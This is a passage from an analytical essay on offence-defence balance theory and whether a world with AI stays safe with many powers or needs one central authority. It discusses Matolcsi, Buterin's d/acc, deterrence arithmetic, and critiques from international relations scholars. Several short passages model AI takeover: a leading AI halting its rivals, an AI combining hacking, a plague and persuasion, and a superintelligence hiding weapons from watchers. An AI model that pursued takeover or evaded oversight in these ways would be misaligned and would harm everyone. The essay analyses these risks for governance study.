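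Matolcsi suggests that one way a divided world might stay safe is if defence became nearly perfect, with flawless missile interceptors and protection against any engineered disease. When he asked a prominent AI safety researcher how such protection might work, the researcher suggested living in bunkers for a while or injecting tiny robots into everyone. Matolcsi thinks that if American voters were told they needed the injections because Eritrea might build a biological weapon, they would ask why nobody stops Eritrea instead. He therefore expects the leading countries to choose prevention, rewarding nuclear powers that give up their weapons and disabling the arsenals of any that refuse. If the United States and China race instead of cooperating, he expects a war that may leave the winner able to disarm everyone else.

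This makes his version of the argument harder to answer with new defensive technology. The argument holds even if defence is possible, as long as it burdens voters more than disarming other people would.

Matolcsi predicts an authority, which he does not quite call a world government, that would control armed force and the development of more powerful AI. He hopes it would leave countries sovereign in everything else. He finds the prospect alarming, and would prefer that nations agree to halt AI development and grow friendlier over time. He mainly wants whoever ends up in control to stop making AI more capable for a long time, since the race that had justified the hurry would be over.

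His forecast of either endless hostility or a monopoly on force leaves out at least two possibilities. One is that powers become friendly but stay independent, like France and Germany, which still have separate armies. He hopes for friendlier nations, and suggests that war between great powers might one day become as unthinkable as war between those two is now, but he counts this as a route to unipolarity. A second possibility is that rivals stay hostile but keep one another in check, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes for AI projects.

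Some who share Matolcsi's view rely on the length of the future. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay on who should control superintelligent AI, grants that mutual deterrence might hold through a transition, but adds that if accidents or defections are possible, they will eventually happen. This is true if the yearly risk never falls. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for five centuries is less than 1 per cent. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance of never having a disaster is about 82 per cent. The argument therefore depends on the risk staying high. The essay argues that it will, because AI will keep producing new weapons and tactics before rivals have adjusted to the old ones.

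The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that a single centre of power may look like the natural end point partly because central solutions are easier to imagine. An agency that bans a weapon is much easier to picture than thousands of separate arrangements that together make the weapon useless. Ngo's *Distributed vs centralized agents* contrasts the efficiency of centralised systems with the robustness of distributed ones. Theorists may undervalue robustness because it means doing well in situations nobody predicted, which is difficult to model at all, while efficiency is fairly easy to define and model.

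One reader of the post replied that a single centre is likely, mainly because nothing else is stable rather than because people want one. On this view, the first AI system able to stop the others from advancing will do so, even if it is well-meaning. That may be right about systems that can overtake one another within weeks, but it assumes that the leader can act before the others notice or retaliate. Neither superpower managed that in the Cold War after the first few years.

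The makers of the AI 2040 scenario paid for a critique of it, in which Ngo made a related point. The scenario treats a race between the United States and China as the default, and Ngo compared this to the reasoning of John von Neumann, who is said to have favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its arsenal because war was coming anyway. The superpowers never reached the outcome that his game theory seemed to predict, and an attack would have brought about the war he expected. Ngo expects AI to cause so much political conflict inside both the United States and China that their leaders will become cautious.

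Both sides also appeal to history. Sceptics note that independent states have coexisted in Europe for centuries. A defender of the unipolar forecast answered that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, while about seven occupy the same territory today, almost all members of the European Union and NATO. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* adds that some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when attackers have the advantage, and that the strongest powers have tended to control ever more territory. Since 1945, however, the trend has reversed. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, even though the most destructive weapons ever made appeared in the same period.

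### One weapon without a defence

Matolcsi is mostly concerned with states. A related argument is about small groups using AI to design weapons, and it directly challenges plans such as Buterin's for spreading defensive technology. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives the simplest version, which is that such plans need a defence against every cheap weapon that could destroy civilisation, so they fail if even one has no defence. Suppose AI made twenty such weapons possible, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting an adequate defence in time. The chance of having adequate defences against all twenty in time would be only about 36 per cent.

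The post's candidates for the exception include mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules) and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Monitoring sewage, screening DNA orders and checking customers' identities might together deal with ordinary pathogens, but mirror life could still get past antibiotics and outbreak response plans. Attackers can also choose where to concentrate their effort. Releasing two diseases at once costs less than preparing for several, and an attacker can avoid an expensive missile shield by putting the bomb in a shipping container. The post also claims that defensive spending must grow exponentially as threats multiply, while attackers' spending grows only linearly. It gives no model for this, and some defences, such as cleaner indoor air, work against many diseases at once.

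It concludes that the United States and China should monopolise the most powerful AI and stop everyone else from developing it, much as the nuclear powers tried to limit the spread of the bomb. Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and most other purposes, under central control. It argues that mutual deterrence cannot replace such a monopoly because deterrence breaks down as the number of armed actors grows. Even someone confident that defences will arrive has a reason to want a temporary monopoly, since installing defences everywhere takes time and nobody can recall a powerful AI model once it is released.

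But like defence, control could fail because of a single exception, such as one stolen model or one hidden computing site. According to the post, enforcement will probably also become more intrusive and less effective as AI gets cheaper to train. The risk of a single exception makes it dangerous to rely on defence alone, but to show that monopoly is safer, one would have to compare how often each fails.

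*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* accepts that preventing every secret weapons project would take surveillance of nearly all computing and manufacturing. Whoever ran that surveillance would hold the ultimate power, which would defeat the purpose of distributing AI. The essay even prefers that as few people as possible control the first superhuman systems. But it also supports wide access to AI that cannot yet design such weapons, and allows that encryption and AI inspectors might let many parties share the surveillance without any of them being able to abuse it.

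A commenter on the earlier post made the sharpest reply, denying that a small group could ever defeat the strongest powers, because biological weapons act slowly and one drone swarm can stop another. The commenter thought small groups could still do the powerful serious harm, and that this was desirable. On this view, rulers had to take peasants into account once a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and democracy rests on that threat. The commenter's example of the alternative was North Korea, where the government has terrible weapons and the people have none. The post's writer admitted giving too little weight to rulers who actively want to oppress, but answered that North Koreans would have been better off if their government had never obtained the bomb.

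The comparison with firearms is a weak defence of cheap weapons in general. A rifle lets one person threaten a few others, so political influence goes to whichever side can bring many people together. A weapon that one person can use to kill millions gives a fanatic as much influence as a mass movement, and the fanatic is more likely to use it.

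## The case for keeping many powers and strengthening defence

Buterin agrees with the advocates of a single authority that a divided world is in danger when attacking is easy. But he thinks people can make attacking harder by choosing which technologies to build first. He made this argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and returned to it in his January 2025 update and in *Balance of Power* that December. He calls this approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and lets the "d" also stand for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

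### Why defence might protect freedom

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and many of them could not name their president. He credits this loosely governed country's survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. He says much the same of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where many peoples long lived outside the control of any state. His example of terrain that favours attackers is the open Eurasian steppe. He thinks conditions are best where trade is easy and invasion is difficult, as on islands.

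These are a few examples rather than a survey, and mountains have sheltered warlords as well as democrats. A medieval castle protected a baron from both his king and his peasants. Strong defence preserves whoever has it, whether or not they are free. Buterin accepts this and says he wants defence like Switzerland's rather than a feudal lord's.

He therefore judges a technology by how far it helps people protect themselves rather than harm others, and how far it spreads power rather than concentrating it. A national surveillance network might stop many attackers but would concentrate power, while a published recipe for a deadly virus would spread power but help people do harm. He looks for technologies in four domains that both protect people and spread power.

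| Domain | Threat | One of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet that works when local networks fail |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Better air filtering in buildings |
| Cyber | Attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove they are citizens without revealing who they are |
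| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users who normally disagree both find them helpful |

Buterin's satellite example, Starlink, shows how hard it is for a technology to be both defensive and decentralised. It helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia invaded, but a single company controls it. His broader point about physical defence is stronger. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blasts and initial radiation, so towns that could feed and power themselves would save many lives even if no missile interceptor worked.

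In the 2025 update, Buterin considers what would happen if a society dropped defence, decentralisation or acceleration from the programme. Without defence, spreading AI widely might prevent one feared group from becoming dictators, but it would leave everyone exposed to attack. Without decentralisation, central authorities would themselves become a danger. He points to Covid, which may have come from government-funded research (its origin remains disputed), and to the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne. Without acceleration, people would lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheated most cleverly would get ahead. He grants that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have succeeded so far, but doubts that such restraint can last forever.

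Matolcsi expected voters to prefer disarming other countries to living with burdensome defences. Buterin has some evidence that people also dislike monopolies. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather see a single company, government or multinational body monopolise advanced AI for a decade or see everyone wait ten years for it. Most respondents chose delay in every poll, and in seven of them by at least two to one. But people who answer polls from a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust authority more than most, and the polls did not offer d/acc as a choice.

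He also does not assume that many rival AI systems would stay in balance. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he said the balance depends on how the systems grow. If every system doubles in capability each year, one that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. If more capable systems also improve faster, the leader's advantage widens, and one sudden discovery could end the contest. Ethereum, his own blockchain, is a small example of the problem. Its developers did not want any one program to run more than half of the network, and the largest program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent only because people worked to reduce it.

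Buterin's long-term answer is to connect human brains to computers, so that the most capable minds remain partly human. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to building an aeroplane around a bird. He argued that if competition is as fierce as Buterin fears, whoever leaves out the human part will win. Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, depends heavily on social skill, which humans have evolved and AI systems already train on.

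### Changing the order of inventions

Buterin says d/acc grew out of differential technological development, an older idea that Bostrom proposed in 2002. The idea is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Even if both will arrive eventually, the order matters. For example, if cheap tools for designing viruses arrive five years before a fast way of making vaccines, the world is exposed for those five years, whereas it may never face a virus it can't counter if the fast way of making vaccines arrives five years earlier than the tools.

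*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes an ambitious version, in which governments would delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together while investing in safety research. According to the paper, governments probably could not coordinate well enough to do this, but delaying AI alone could still help because AI is probably the largest "step risk", a danger that comes from passing through a transition rather than from each year spent waiting. The delay should end when another year of safety research would remove less risk than other dangerous inventions would add in that year. Suppose research removes one percentage point of risk in the first year and half as much in each following year, while other technologies add 0.2 points a year. Waiting then lowers total risk in each of the first three years and raises it in the fourth.

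Defenders may also have a head start. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that new capabilities usually begin expensive and get cheaper. The atomic bomb project, for example, employed about one in a thousand American workers at its peak. A large, well-funded group could therefore use a new discovery for defence before a small group could afford to use it for attack. If an attack costs $1 billion when it first becomes possible, and the price halves every two years, the price will take about twenty years to fall to $1 million. If AI makes the price halve every six months, defenders have about five years. The head start also depends on the attackers being small, since a hostile government could pay the early price.

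How fast people adopt a technology matters for a related reason. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator that controls how fast a technology of unknown safety may spread. Going slowly lets the regulator learn whether the technology is harmful and gives others time to develop remedies. In the model, remedies can become harder to find as the technology spreads, and a year of delay is then worth more early on than later.

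Buterin had originally said little about slowing anything down. AI safety researchers made the criticism he found most compelling, which was that his defences might take fifty years to build while superintelligence might arrive in six. One of the two stopgaps he proposed in reply is legal liability, which could fall not only on those who build or use a harmful AI system but also on the owners of any equipment it takes over. A company whose computers an AI could hijack would then have a reason to secure them in advance.

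He would support the other only if liability seemed too weak. It is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permits would cover every chip at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company. Buterin prefers this to a plan in which the United States races ahead and then forces limits on China. But it is a substantial concession for someone who distrusts central power, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. He expects it to provide only a little extra time, since a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

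The defences also need funding. Businesses struggle to profit from a vaccine design or security tool that anyone may copy, and Buterin does not expect the profit motive alone to produce the right technologies. He wants new ways to fund public goods without a central planner choosing the projects. Without such funding, a programme that relies on building the right things first would depend largely on philanthropists.

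### The attacker's dilemma

A world of many powers can also discourage attacks that it cannot block. In 2026 Naci Cankaya, who works on ways of monitoring AI hardware, argued that such a world can stay stable without a ruler as long as attackers expect attacking to leave them worse off.

People who work in security more often talk about the defender's dilemma, in which a defender has to stop every attempt while an attacker needs to succeed only once. After its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told the British government that "we have only to be lucky once". The attacker's dilemma is the reverse. Someone who breaks into a computer network must avoid mistakes from the first intrusion to the final theft, because the defender needs to notice only one. If the operation takes ten steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the defender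 has about a 40 per cent chance of discovering it. Larger operations also need more people, any of whom might expose the plan.

Whether an attack is worthwhile then depends on the attacker's potential gain, the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose a government considers secretly stealing an AI system worth $10 billion to it. If the victims identify the thief, they can make the stolen system useless and impose sanctions that cost the thief $30 billion. If the chance of identification is *q*, the expected value of the theft in billions of dollars is 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, or 10 − 40*q*. The theft is worthwhile only if *q* is below 25 per cent.

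The victims must both notice the theft and work out who did it. If they have a 50 per cent chance of noticing and then a 40 per cent chance of identifying the thief, *q* is 20 per cent and the thief can expect to gain $2 billion. If better forensic work doubles the chance of identification to 80 per cent, *q* rises to 40 per cent and the thief should expect to lose $6 billion.

Taking away the gains matters too. A thief who could keep using the system after exposure would expect to profit at any *q* below a third. If *q* were 30 per cent, that thief would expect to gain $1 billion, while one who lost the system would expect to lose $2 billion.

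This is deterrence by punishment, as in the Cold War, so it could work even if theft remained far cheaper than security. Unlike in the Cold War, many countries could share the work of punishment, through sanctions or lost trade. But each country may then leave the costly part to someone else, a problem Christensen and Snyder found among allies. A threat of $30 billion in sanctions would not deter a thief who expects most countries to keep trading.

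Cankaya accepts that some attackers act from spite or old grievances, or misjudge their own interests, but hopes that the cooperative majority will be strong enough to keep the system stable anyway. That may be true for theft and limited war, which a society can survive and then punish. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* doubted that it would stay true once superintelligent AI existed. Such an AI might build weapons underground or in space, where rivals could not watch, and its first attack might leave nobody able to respond.

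Engineered disease is a difficult case even without superintelligence. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin worries about artificial plagues partly because someone could release one without anyone learning who made it. If *q* were 1 per cent, an attacker who stood to gain $10 billion would have to face a $990 billion penalty for the attack to be no longer profitable. Someone who wanted mass death for its own sake might ignore even that penalty, so a divided world would still need working defences or policing.

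### Can strong defences make up for weak ones?

On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin put the computer scientist Wei Dai's version of the argument about one weapon without a defence to Buterin. Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction, including any that favour attackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives much the same reason for pessimism about defensive acceleration. It calls effective defence in every relevant domain a very strong requirement, though it says the approach is likely to avoid some risks.

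Buterin replied that domains that favour defenders can compensate for one that favours attackers. He said that cannons ruined castles, but that it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. One listener found this baffling, because secure computers do nothing to stop a biological virus and nuclear weapons plainly favour attack. The cannon is also an awkward example for someone who wants to preserve independence, since according to Herz it ended the independence of the barons.

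Strong defences in one domain can make up for weak defences in another when an attack has to succeed in both. Buterin lists ways an AI might take over the world, including hacking computers, creating a plague and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Suppose an AI has independent chances of success of 90 per cent at hacking, 50 per cent at creating the plague and 10 per cent at persuasion. If it needs all three, its chance of taking over is 4.5 per cent, because strong defences against persuasion make up for terrible computer security. If any one is enough, its chance is 95.5 per cent.

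Conquest usually resembles the first case, because it takes several steps and failure at any of them can ruin the plan. Mass killing is closer to the second case, because a sufficiently deadly and contagious disease might be enough without hacking or propaganda. Buterin's reply therefore gives more reason to think that many powers can keep their independence than that their citizens will survive.

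When one defence fails, strength in other areas can still reduce the damage, as local supplies of food and power would after a nuclear attack. How much this helps depends on the weapon. It could help a great deal after an attack that destroys ten cities, but much less after one that leaves nowhere safe to recover.

Buterin finds it plausible that fully developed technology will be reasonably favourable to defence, but he expects sudden advances along the way to tempt governments into attacking while old defences are failing. He told Wiblin that he was open to slowing particular fields if necessary, so he does not claim that acceleration alone will get the world through the transition.

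### When defensive tools help attackers

The same invention often serves both sides, which makes it hard to speed up defence alone. Buterin admits that his categories are imperfect. He considers nuclear power neutral, for instance, although nuclear weapons favour attack, and a technology's effect may change over time. He thinks unclear cases are no reason to abandon the distinction, just as disputes about taxation are no reason to abandon the idea of freedom. That argument works for air filters, which are hard to use as weapons, but less well for tools whose main function is equally useful to both sides.

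Software that finds flaws in other software can help attackers break in, but it can also help developers make repairs. Buterin expects the defender to win in the end, because developers could run a perfect bug-finder on every program before releasing it and leave attackers nothing to find. This requires developers to have a tool at least as good as the attackers' and to use it first. Programs already in use are harder to protect, because even after a flaw is found, the repair still has to be installed on everyone's machines.

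Human bodies are harder still to repair. Wiblin suggested that contests between machines might favour defence because engineers can change the machine under attack, whereas nobody can rewrite human biology each time someone designs a new disease. Buterin thought defenders could quickly adapt their tests to a modified version of a known virus, but would find a completely unfamiliar virus much harder to detect. Both men saw more promise in general protections such as clean air, which do not require anyone to predict the attacker's design.

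Some defences are dangerous because they help their owner attack, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did in 1973. A country with a reliable missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation. Buterin's preference for technologies that spread power partly answers this problem, because no country would have this advantage if they all had shields. But countries would be unlikely to get them at the same time, and the first to have one could threaten the rest until they caught up.

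## The case that the balance does not decide the matter

Jervis, Herz and Buterin draw different lessons for a divided world, but all three start by asking whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Sceptics doubt that this question has an answer for the world as a whole. They add that even where analysts can answer it for two countries, the answer often matters less than those countries' relations with each other and with their neighbours.

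### A term with too many meanings

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed how scholars had used the term "offence-defence balance" and found that they meant quite different things by it. Some meant the ease of taking territory or of defeating an army. Others meant a state's ability to protect its population, the mobility of its weapons, the amount each side had to spend, or the gain from striking first. Levy objected that a claim can be plausible under one definition and trivial under another. For example, if an advantage for attackers means that conquest is easy, it would be a discovery that such an advantage makes governments strike first. But if it means that a state gains by striking first, the claim is only that governments strike first when they gain by it. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory.

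Writers on newer technologies face the same problem. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the balance in cyberspace could refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do, how far they can be used to coerce, or how difficult it is to attack or defend, and a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. The paper recommends asking only which way AI will shift the balance, because the goal is to push it towards defence wherever it now stands.

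That avoids some pointless arguments, but the different meanings can shift in different directions. A new security tool might make break-ins rarer but more harmful on average, because only the most skilled intruders, who do the most harm, would still get in. A shift towards defence also does not always leave states better off. If *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* is right that states fare worst when neither attackers nor defenders have a large advantage, a world that starts with attackers far ahead has to get worse before it gets better as defence improves.

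### Sorting weapons and adding them up

Governments tried to limit or ban offensive weapons at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, and failed. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, names one kind of equipment that is almost unambiguously offensive, the bridging gear that lets an army cross rivers inside enemy territory. Most equipment is harder to classify. Theorists have generally thought that mobility favours attackers and firepower favours defenders, but Van Evera thinks railways, which made armies far more mobile, helped the defenders of 1914. Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, uses railways, modern artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons to challenge the practice of classifying inventions as favouring attack or defence.

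This failure does only limited damage to the cost ratio, because both armies can carry the same rifle and it may still save more money for the one in the trench. Lynn-Jones therefore holds that the theory doesn't need to classify weapons. Buterin's programme does need to, or at least it needs to predict which side a technology will help, because it is meant to guide what people build.

Supporters of the theory also disagree about what should go into the ratio. Lynn-Jones distinguishes four versions. Two come from Jervis and Van Evera. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a third in 1998, and the military analyst Stephen Biddle has proposed a fourth, based on how well armies use what they have.

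| Version | What determines the balance | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Jervis | Technology | The whole international system |
| Van Evera | Technology, military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments, alliances and more | A system, a region or a pair of states |
| Glaser and Kaufmann | Technology, geography, nationalism, and whether captured resources help pay for the conquest | One state attacking another |
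| Biddle | Skill in using forces | One state fighting another |

Only the version based on technology gives a single figure for the world at a given time. To show that it is measurable, Lynn-Jones imagined a yearly exercise at an American army training ground. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander gets more and more money until the attack succeeds in, say, nine exercises out of ten. If the defender had $100 million and the attacker needed $250 million, the balance would be 2.5:1. If the attacker needed only $180 million ten years later, technology would have shifted the balance towards attack.

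Lynn-Jones compares this to the consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that few people buy but still gives some idea of the trend. The comparison is fair, but a price index is useful because most prices move roughly together, whereas an invention that helps attackers in the Californian desert may not help them across a strait or in a city. The exercise also holds skill constant, although armies differ in skill. Biddle argues that modern attackers succeed when they disperse, hide, suppress the defenders' fire and quickly exploit any breakthrough, and that their chances improve if the defenders have deployed with too little depth or kept no mobile reserve. If he is right, two armies with identical equipment could get opposite results.

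Van Evera's version covers much more of what matters in war, but it has to add unlike things together. For example, he judged that in the late 1930s Germany overestimated how far diplomacy favoured an aggressor, while other powers overestimated the military strength of defence. He let these opposite errors cancel out and coded beliefs in the period as close to reality, although nearly all of them were wrong. The political scientist Richard Betts called the combined measure a "gross megavariable". Critics also suspect circular reasoning, because a measure that includes almost everything that helps an invader is bound to be high when invasions happen. Van Evera challenged the critics to find mistakes in his codings and maintained that the theory passes many tests.

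### One pair of states at a time

Glaser and Kaufmann avoid much of this difficulty by calculating the usual ratio of costs for one state attacking another with a stated aim, rather than for the whole world. The analyst takes the defender's forces as given and estimates what the attacker would have to spend, considering the terrain, the available weapons and how hard the population would resist. They assume that both sides choose the best forces and plans open to them, which keeps differences in skill out of the ratio.

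Military staffs already do something like this. Lynn-Jones points out that the method is close to the one used by John Mearsheimer, a leading critic of the theory, who compared forces, terrain and technology to judge whether the Soviet army could win quickly in central Europe. If a critic of the theory and its defenders make nearly the same calculations, the claim that nobody can measure the balance is too strong.

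In *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, an exchange of letters, Davis, Finel and colleagues dispute Van Evera's work and that of Glaser and Kaufmann, and Glaser and Kaufmann reply. By Lynn-Jones's summary, critics object that Glaser and Kaufmann's definition ignores how the two sides' choices affect each other in war and fails to separate the balance from power and skill. The definition also assumes that states make the best choices, which is a weakness in a theory meant to explain what governments do. The generals of 1914 did not choose the best plans open to them, so a correct estimate of the balance would have predicted less aggression than there was.

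A larger drawback of Glaser and Kaufmann's definition is that it gives no single balance for the whole system. Ten powers form 45 pairs, and each pair has two balances because either state might be the attacker, so there are 90 ratios for each objective. Glaser and Kaufmann allow for general predictions only where one factor, such as nuclear weapons, dominates in every pair. They also leave alliances and first-strike advantage out of the ratio. Lynn-Jones concludes that their version of the theory can help explain why two particular states arm or fight, but explains little about how often a whole system goes to war or how many states it will contain. He had earlier defended the version based on technology, but by 2001 he was advising his colleagues to stop looking for *the* balance and say which of several theories they were using.

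### Countryland and its neighbours

The forum essay about three invented countries, Countryland, Nationplace and Stateground, applies this way of thinking to AI and biotechnology. It calls the belief in a single offense-defense balance the most important misconception in the field, and uses the countries to show what goes wrong when people rely on it.

Countryland must spend three times as much as Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace, a balance of 3:1. Nationplace, however, needs to spend only a sixth as much as Countryland to seize half of Countryland, a balance of 1:6, because Countryland is flat and exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack. From the first ratio alone, one might expect Countryland not to attack.

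But Countryland also has to consider the cost of defending itself. It needs $3 to attack for every dollar Nationplace spends on defence, and $6 to defend for every dollar Nationplace spends on attack, so defence costs it twice as much. Nationplace has the advantage either way, but a bigger one in attack. It can offset a dollar of Countryland's attacking forces with about 33 cents of defence, and overcome a dollar of Countryland's defences with about 17 cents of attack. If both countries expect a war, each would therefore rather start it than wait to be attacked.

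The essayist multiplies the two ratios to get what the literature calls the compound balance, which is 3:1 × 1:6, or 1:2, and favours attack. Countryland then spends billions on a wall that makes invasion more costly. This changes the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. The middle row of the table shows the result for a cheaper wall, which is not in the original example.

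| | Countryland attacks | Nationplace attacks | Compound balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No wall** | 3:1 | 1:6 | 1:2, favours attack |
| **Cheaper wall** | 3:1 | 1:2 | 3:2, favours defence |
| **Full wall** | 3:1 | 1:1 | 3:1, favours defence |

Jervis's security dilemma depends on a frightened government comparing striking with waiting, and the compound figure captures that comparison. It is less informative about a greedy government. With the cheaper wall, Nationplace could still overcome Countryland's defences at half their cost, and a government that wanted the land would care about that ratio rather than the compound figure. The compound figure also assumes that each country's rival spends similar amounts on attack and defence. If, with no wall, Nationplace spent $10 billion on defence and only $2 billion on attacking forces, Countryland would need $30 billion to attack but $12 billion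 to defend itself, so waiting would be cheaper even though the compound balance was still 1:2.

The wall also has an effect that neither ratio measures. Stateground, the third country, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious disease. It has never used the disease on Countryland because it fears the infection would spread back to its own people, whom it is too poor to protect. A sealed border removes most of that fear, so the wall that protects Countryland from one neighbour also makes it much less risky for Stateground to attack.

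The essayist suggests combining the two pairs with a geometric mean. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, this gives √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, so the system as a whole favours attackers even after a large and successful investment in defence. The essayist admits that the choice of averaging rule is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on it. An ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which favours defence. If the defender's cost is written first in each ratio, the ordinary average favours attackers by about 25 to 1. One could also weight each conflict by the harm it would do, or look only at the worst pair, as someone worried about human extinction probably should.

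Real walls don't stop epidemics so completely, and the essayist grants that the danger might disappear if enough people still crossed the border. But the same mechanism can operate without a wall or a disease, since Nationplace might stockpile defensive equipment against Countryland and frighten Stateground into building an offensive army. Lynn-Jones notes that buck-passing can work in the same way, when a country secure behind its own borders stays out of an alliance that would have protected others.

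### Statecraft against invention

The essayist therefore criticises what the essay calls "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety from new technologies comes mainly from speeding up defensive ones. The essayist argues that people worried about catastrophic risk put too much effort into inventions and too little into institutions that build alliances, investigate threats and deal with them reliably. The essay calls this mood a "cult of the defensive" and compares it to the faith in attack before 1914. In the example, Countryland could have allied with Stateground before building the wall, or spent the money on protection from disease and accepted some danger from Nationplace.

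Buterin's programme is the essay's main example of the general approach, but the word "naive" only partly fits him. He asks whether a technology spreads power as well as whether it protects, expects some inventions to shift over time between helping defenders and helping attackers, and would accept a temporary cut in computing power if liability law was not enough. The essayist also regards carefully chosen defences as an important part of protection against catastrophe, so their remaining disagreement is about priorities. The essay's invented countries show that defence in one place can make another place less safe. This is weaker support for the essay's conclusion than the essay suggests, because it doesn't establish how often this happens or that diplomats are better than engineers at preventing it.

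Part of the disagreement over whether statecraft or technology keeps the peace is about how to define the balance. Van Evera counts alliances as part of the balance, so for him a treaty that protects a weak state shifts the balance towards defence. Glaser and Kaufmann leave alliances out, so for them the same treaty keeps the peace in spite of the balance. The claim that peace depends more on alliances than on inventions is therefore consistent with Van Evera's theory, but it contradicts any theory in which technology determines whether there is peace.

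Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, takes a position between the sceptics and the theorists. He argues that politics gives governments reasons for rivalry, such as fear, ideology, prestige or a wish for territory, while the balance affects whether they think they can get what they want by force without unacceptable losses. His examples come from a school that mostly dismisses the balance but, he argues, relies on it without admitting it. Its members make claims about how hard it is to attack, for instance that oceans stop great powers from dominating distant regions, and that wars become more likely when an army sees a way to win by blitzkrieg.

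If Blagden is right, neither politics nor technology settles the outcome alone. Suppose two states have a 20 per cent chance of becoming bitter rivals over some decade, and a rival would have a 50 per cent chance of finding attack worthwhile. The chance of war is then 10 per cent. Either diplomacy that halved the first figure or fortification that halved the second would reduce it to 5 per cent. This would explain why the Netherlands and Belgium don't fear each other across an open border, and why a hostile government may leave an island alone for years.

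Blagden is much less hopeful than Jervis about using weapons to show good intentions. A government planning aggression can buy forces that look defensive to reassure its victims, then use many of those forces to attack later. In Blagden's view, a strong defence may discourage an attacker, but it does not give the two sides a reliable way to end their mutual suspicion.

### What survives of the original claim

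Most of the sceptics' difficulties come from conflicts in which either side might attack. They are much smaller when the roles are fixed, as the essayist accepts in the case of a lone terrorist planning to release a disease. There is then only one balance to calculate, rather than two to multiply together. Better defence, such as installing air filters across a city, makes the attack harder without frightening the terrorist into arming or giving anyone a reason to strike first.

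The effect of the ratio still depends on the two sides' budgets. Suppose a defender must spend $1,000 to offset each dollar a terrorist spends, a balance of 1:1,000. If their budgets were equal, the defender would have no hope. But a government that spends $10 billion on protection raises the cost of a successful attack to $10 million, more than most individuals could find. If a cheaper method of attack changed the balance to 1:100,000, the same protection would stop only attackers with less than $100,000. In this case technology has a large effect on the outcome, and an argument about alliances between states has little bearing on it.

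The claim that a divided world must unite or suffer catastrophe rests on four premises. Sceptics do not dispute the first, that independent powers are free to attack one another whatever the balance between attack and defence. The second premise, that technology determines how often attacks succeed and how much they destroy, holds up fairly well for individuals and small groups. For states, it holds only in Blagden's weaker form, in which technology is one influence among several. Even that is open to dispute, since Fearon and others have tested the theory against past wars and found little support for it.

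This weakens the hopeful half of the claim more than the alarming half. The hopeful half, that independent powers can coexist because technology favours defence, requires defence to be favoured for every dangerous weapon, pair of states and objective. Under Glaser and Kaufmann's method, establishing that would take a great many separate estimates. The alarming half is true if there is even one weapon that a small group could use to kill most of humanity and that nobody could stop. Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb would be just as deadly if no one had ever defined a general balance.

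The sceptics don't dispute premise 3, that unifying the world would remove the danger, but they give a reason to doubt premise 4, that nothing else would. Governments can make allies, share warnings and settle quarrels without accepting a common ruler. If politics can prevent a war that technology makes tempting, an advantage for attackers does not by itself force states to unite. How far that helps depends on who is attacking. An alliance with Countryland would give Stateground's government a reason to keep its disease locked away, but it would give no such reason to a technician who stole a sample and wanted to use it.

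## What the history of war shows

If easy attack makes a divided world dangerous, independent states should have fought more often when attacking was easier. For a long time the main evidence that they did was the First World War. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objected that theorists had drawn their ideas largely from that war and then used the same war to test them. A fairer test needs other wars, and a way to tell which periods favoured attackers that doesn't depend on how often states fought.

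### Europe from 1495 to 1559

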